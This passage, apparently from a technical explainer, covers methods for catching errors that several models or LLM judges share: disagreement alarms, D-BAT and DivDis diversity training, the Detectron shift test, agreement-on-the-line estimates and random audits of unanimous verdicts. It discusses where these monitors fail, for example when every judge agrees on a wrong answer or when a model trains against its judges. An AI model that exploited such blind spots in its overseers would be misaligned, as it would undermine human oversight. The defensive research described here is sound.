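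Disagreement also sets a logical limit on how accurate a group of judges can be. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) describes an alarm that goes off only when the judges' verdicts prove that at least one judge falls short of a required accuracy, so it has no false positives. For example, if two judges disagree on 12 of 100 cases, they have made at least 12 errors between them, so they cannot both be more than 94% accurate. But *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) acknowledges that this logic can never show that judges who agree are wrong.

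### Training models to disagree

Models often share an error because they all learned the same easy cue. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can label every photograph correctly using either the animal or the background. If the background is easier to learn, every member of an ordinary ensemble may use it, and they will all classify a cow on a beach as a camel.

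Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, propose a method called D-BAT that pushes a second model towards a different cue. They train the first model normally, then train the second to minimise

error on the training data + α · agreement with the first model on unlabelled data

For two classes, the agreement on an input is

agreement = −log(p₁(cow) · p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) · p₂(cow))

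where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. If the first model gives "camel" a probability of 0.9 for the cow on the beach and the second does the same, the penalty is −log 0.18, or 1.71. If the second model gives "cow" 0.9, the penalty is −log 0.82, or 0.20. The second model must still classify the training photographs correctly, so it can lower the penalty by learning to recognise the animals.

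Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour in the training data, but the colours were random in the test data. A model trained in the ordinary way reached 12.3% accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned the colours. The better of the two D-BAT models reached 90.2%.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, which gives one network several heads and trains them to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled data. Independence is a better aim than maximum disagreement, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another head is using the same cue. If each unlabelled photograph shows one of two animals on one of two backgrounds, and all four combinations are equally common, an animal classifier and a background classifier agree on half of the photographs and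 their mutual information is zero. An animal classifier and its exact opposite never agree, but their mutual information is one bit because each answer determines the other.

Lee and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs in which waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. They measured accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. An ordinary two-member ensemble scored 34.8%, and using a few labels to choose its better member raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis scored 82.4% after using 16 labels to choose between its two heads, which differed enough for the choice to matter.

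The same approach might help with the moved coin in CoinRun, where critics learned to value the end wall. If the critics were given unlabelled levels with the coin in different places, one might learn to value the coin and another the wall, and their disagreement would reveal the ambiguity. However, neither paper tested value estimates.

Both methods also depend on the unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that performance can drop significantly when the cues coincide too often or too rarely for the method in use. If 90% of the unlabelled photographs showed the usual pairings, an animal classifier and a background classifier would have a mutual information of 0.53 bits, and DivDis would penalise them even though they are the pair of heads it should find. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that if the unlabelled data are easy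 to distinguish from the training data, D-BAT's second model may learn to recognise them and reverse its answers there, without learning a useful new cue.

Mistakes in the training labels survive in both methods, because every model still has to fit those labels.

### Testing a batch for harmful shift

An engineer can wait for new data and then check whether a different model could also fit the training data but give different answers on the new data, instead of preparing a diverse ensemble in advance. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turns this check into a test called Detectron.

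Detectron takes a small batch of N unlabelled inputs and trains a new classifier to minimise

error on the training data + λ · failure to disagree with the deployed model on the batch

with λ = 1/(N + 1). For a batch of 20, disagreeing on every input earns at most 20/21 of the credit for getting one more training example right, so the new classifier should disagree only where the training data permit it. Detectron trains up to five such classifiers, each concentrating on the inputs where the earlier ones still agreed with the deployed model. It then counts the share of the batch on which any of them disagreed.

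The method repeats the procedure on 100 batches of normal data and raises an alarm if the classifiers disagree on a larger share of the new batch than they do in 95% of the normal ones. Suppose the classifiers manage to disagree on more than 5 of 20 inputs in only 5% of normal batches. If they disagree on 12 in the new batch, the training data determine the answers for that batch less than usual, and the deployed model's confidence in its answers is suspect.

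Ginsberg and colleagues compared Detectron with the disagreement of an ordinary ensemble, at a false-positive rate of 5%. They also tried versions of both that used the entropy of the average prediction. With ten inputs per batch, the methods detected the following shares of shifted batches:

| Shift | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble entropy | Detectron disagreement | Detectron entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
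| Tissue images from a different hospital | 10% | 14% | 97% | 97% |
| Heart-disease records from other health systems | 2% | 13% | 24% | 45% |
| Newly collected everyday photographs | 23% | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The results on tissue images suggest that the members of an ordinary ensemble can agree even where the training data do not justify agreement. Larger batches narrowed the gap. In batches of 50 images, ensemble entropy detected 82% of shifted batches, but ensemble disagreement still detected only 13%.

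Detectron does not show which answers are wrong. It works only if the inputs have changed, so it would probably miss a slippery floor that looks like an ordinary one. If training continues too long, the new classifiers disagree with almost everything, even in normal batches. Ginsberg and colleagues tested only classifiers, though they expect the method to extend to numerical predictions.

Inputs may also change without reducing accuracy. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) analyses a test meant to ignore such changes and proves that, under the paper's assumptions, they trigger false alarms no more often than the user allows.

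### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Other methods use unlabelled data to estimate a model's error rate across a whole batch. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained two copies of a network on the same images with different random seeds. They found that the share of new images on which the copies disagreed was close to each copy's error rate. This is surprising because two networks that are each wrong on 10% of images could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them.

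Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the ensemble of all possible training runs is calibrated. For example, across all the images that 90% of runs would label "cat" and 10% "dog", two randomly chosen runs disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. Calibration means that 90% of these images are cats and 10% are dogs, so a random run is wrong on 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. If the runs share an error and only half the images are cats, the error rate rises to 50%, but the disagreement rate is still 18%.

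The equality held approximately for many shifts between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. But it failed for networks pretrained on a large image collection when they trained on photographs and classified cartoons or sketches, and when they trained on sketches and classified photographs.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) argue in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the method is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires the labels that the method is meant to replace. They also found that ensembles became less calibrated as their members disagreed more, so the estimate is least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when an operator most needs it.

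Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, do not assume calibration. They take many networks and compare how often each pair agrees on familiar data and on new data. On many datasets, the points lie on a straight line after a transformation Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The networks' accuracies then lie on almost the same line:

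Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

An engineer can find a and b from agreement alone. For one set of newly collected photographs, the agreement line had a = 0.857 and b = −0.205, so a network with 95% accuracy on familiar photographs should have about 88.6% accuracy on the new ones. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

Baek and colleagues' best version of the method had an average error of 1.1 percentage points on those photographs. On the tissue images, where neither agreement nor accuracy followed a clear line, the error was 5.5 points. An engineer can check without labels whether agreement follows a line, which makes the method safer to use than most. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that the pattern also held among question-answering language models fine-tuned from different base models.

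But a straight line cannot rule out shared error. Suppose all the networks agree on 20% of the new images, and someone changes the correct labels for those images. Every network's accuracy changes, but the agreement rates and the line through them stay the same. The method works when real shifts do not resemble this example, which is usually the case in practice but is not guaranteed. It may be less reliable for strong language models, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

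*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested the independence assumption behind other label-free estimates by having seven language models judge the same 250 items repeatedly. A model's repeated judgements of an item were strongly correlated in every setting, so counting them as independent evidence gives misleading results.

Gorbett and colleagues tested the 1979 Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rate from patterns of agreement. The method assumes that judges err independently for a given true answer, so it tends to treat agreement on a false claim as a sign that the claim is true. They used it to estimate an upper limit on the rate of false agreement, but for claims about film reviews, the actual rate exceeded that limit in 155 of 234 comparisons.

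### Programs and later outcomes

An exact check can expose an error no matter how many models share it, sometimes with a single test. The faulty adding function that doubled its first number passed the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, but it returns 6 for 3 + 5. It is correct only when the two numbers are equal, so a test on two random whole numbers from 0 to 99 catches the fault 99% of the time. But a program can check only what someone has specified, so it can confirm that a function adds correctly but not that the user wanted addition.

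The natural way to check a value estimate is to compare it with the rewards that follow. If the delivery robot's critics all value a corridor at 8 and the robot then collects a discounted total of 2, the difference includes any error that the critics share. With γ = 0.99, rewards more than 458 steps away carry only 1% of the total weight, so a robot that makes ten decisions a second can complete most of this check within 46 seconds.

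A single outcome is a noisy measurement because the robot may have been unlucky. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 4, it takes about 60 independent journeys to measure the critics' average error to within 1 point with 95% confidence. Fluri and colleagues note a similar limit in chess, where game results show how good an engine is overall but are hard to use for finding flaws in individual decisions.

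Outcomes also reveal errors only in the values of actions that the robot takes. The robot will try an action that all its critics overrate and discover the mistake, for example by falling down a staircase, but it may never try an action that they all underrate. If the reward itself is wrong, collecting more reward data will not expose the error.

### Auditing random cases of agreement

Human reviewers can check cases that no program can. A disagreement alarm normally sends them only the cases on which models disagree, so they miss the errors that all the models share. To find these errors, reviewers can also check some randomly chosen cases on which the models agree.

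If a share p of the agreed cases is wrong, the probability that n randomly chosen cases include at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For this to reach 95% when p is 1%, 0.99ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least log 0.05 / log 0.99, or 299. The number needed is roughly 3/p:

| Share of agreed cases that are wrong | Reviews needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
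| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The total number of agreed cases hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample. Whether a committee has agreed on 100,000 cases or ten million, reviewers who check 299 of them and find no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. Measuring the rate takes more reviews than finding one error. Three errors in 300 reviews would give an estimated rate of 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

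Kohli's nine judges were wrong in 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts, so auditing about 32 of those verdicts at random would probably have revealed an error. Auditing is much harder when failures are rare. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and a panel is unanimous at the same rates as Kohli's, only about one unanimous approval in 4,000 would be for a harmful action. Reviewers would need to check about 12,000 unanimous approvals to have a 95% chance of finding a harmful action.

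These calculations assume that the reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 80%, the number of reviews required rises from 299 to 373. If they share the models' misconception, no number of reviews will expose it. Reviewers should also judge each case before seeing the models' estimates, so that the models' agreement does not influence them.

Operators can find errors faster by reviewing the most suspicious cases of agreement first. When Gorbett and colleagues used their detector on familiar kinds of data, between 31% and 48% of the tenth of agreed claims it ranked most suspicious were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims chosen at random. On one unfamiliar dataset, the advantage almost disappeared, with 40% false among the top-ranked claims and 36% among the random ones. Some reviews should therefore remain random. Only random reviews give a simple estimate of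 the overall error rate, and they can also find errors that the ranking misses.

An audit covers only the cases sampled. New shared errors can appear soon afterward if a robot moves to a new building or a language model keeps training against its judges, so operators have to keep sampling.
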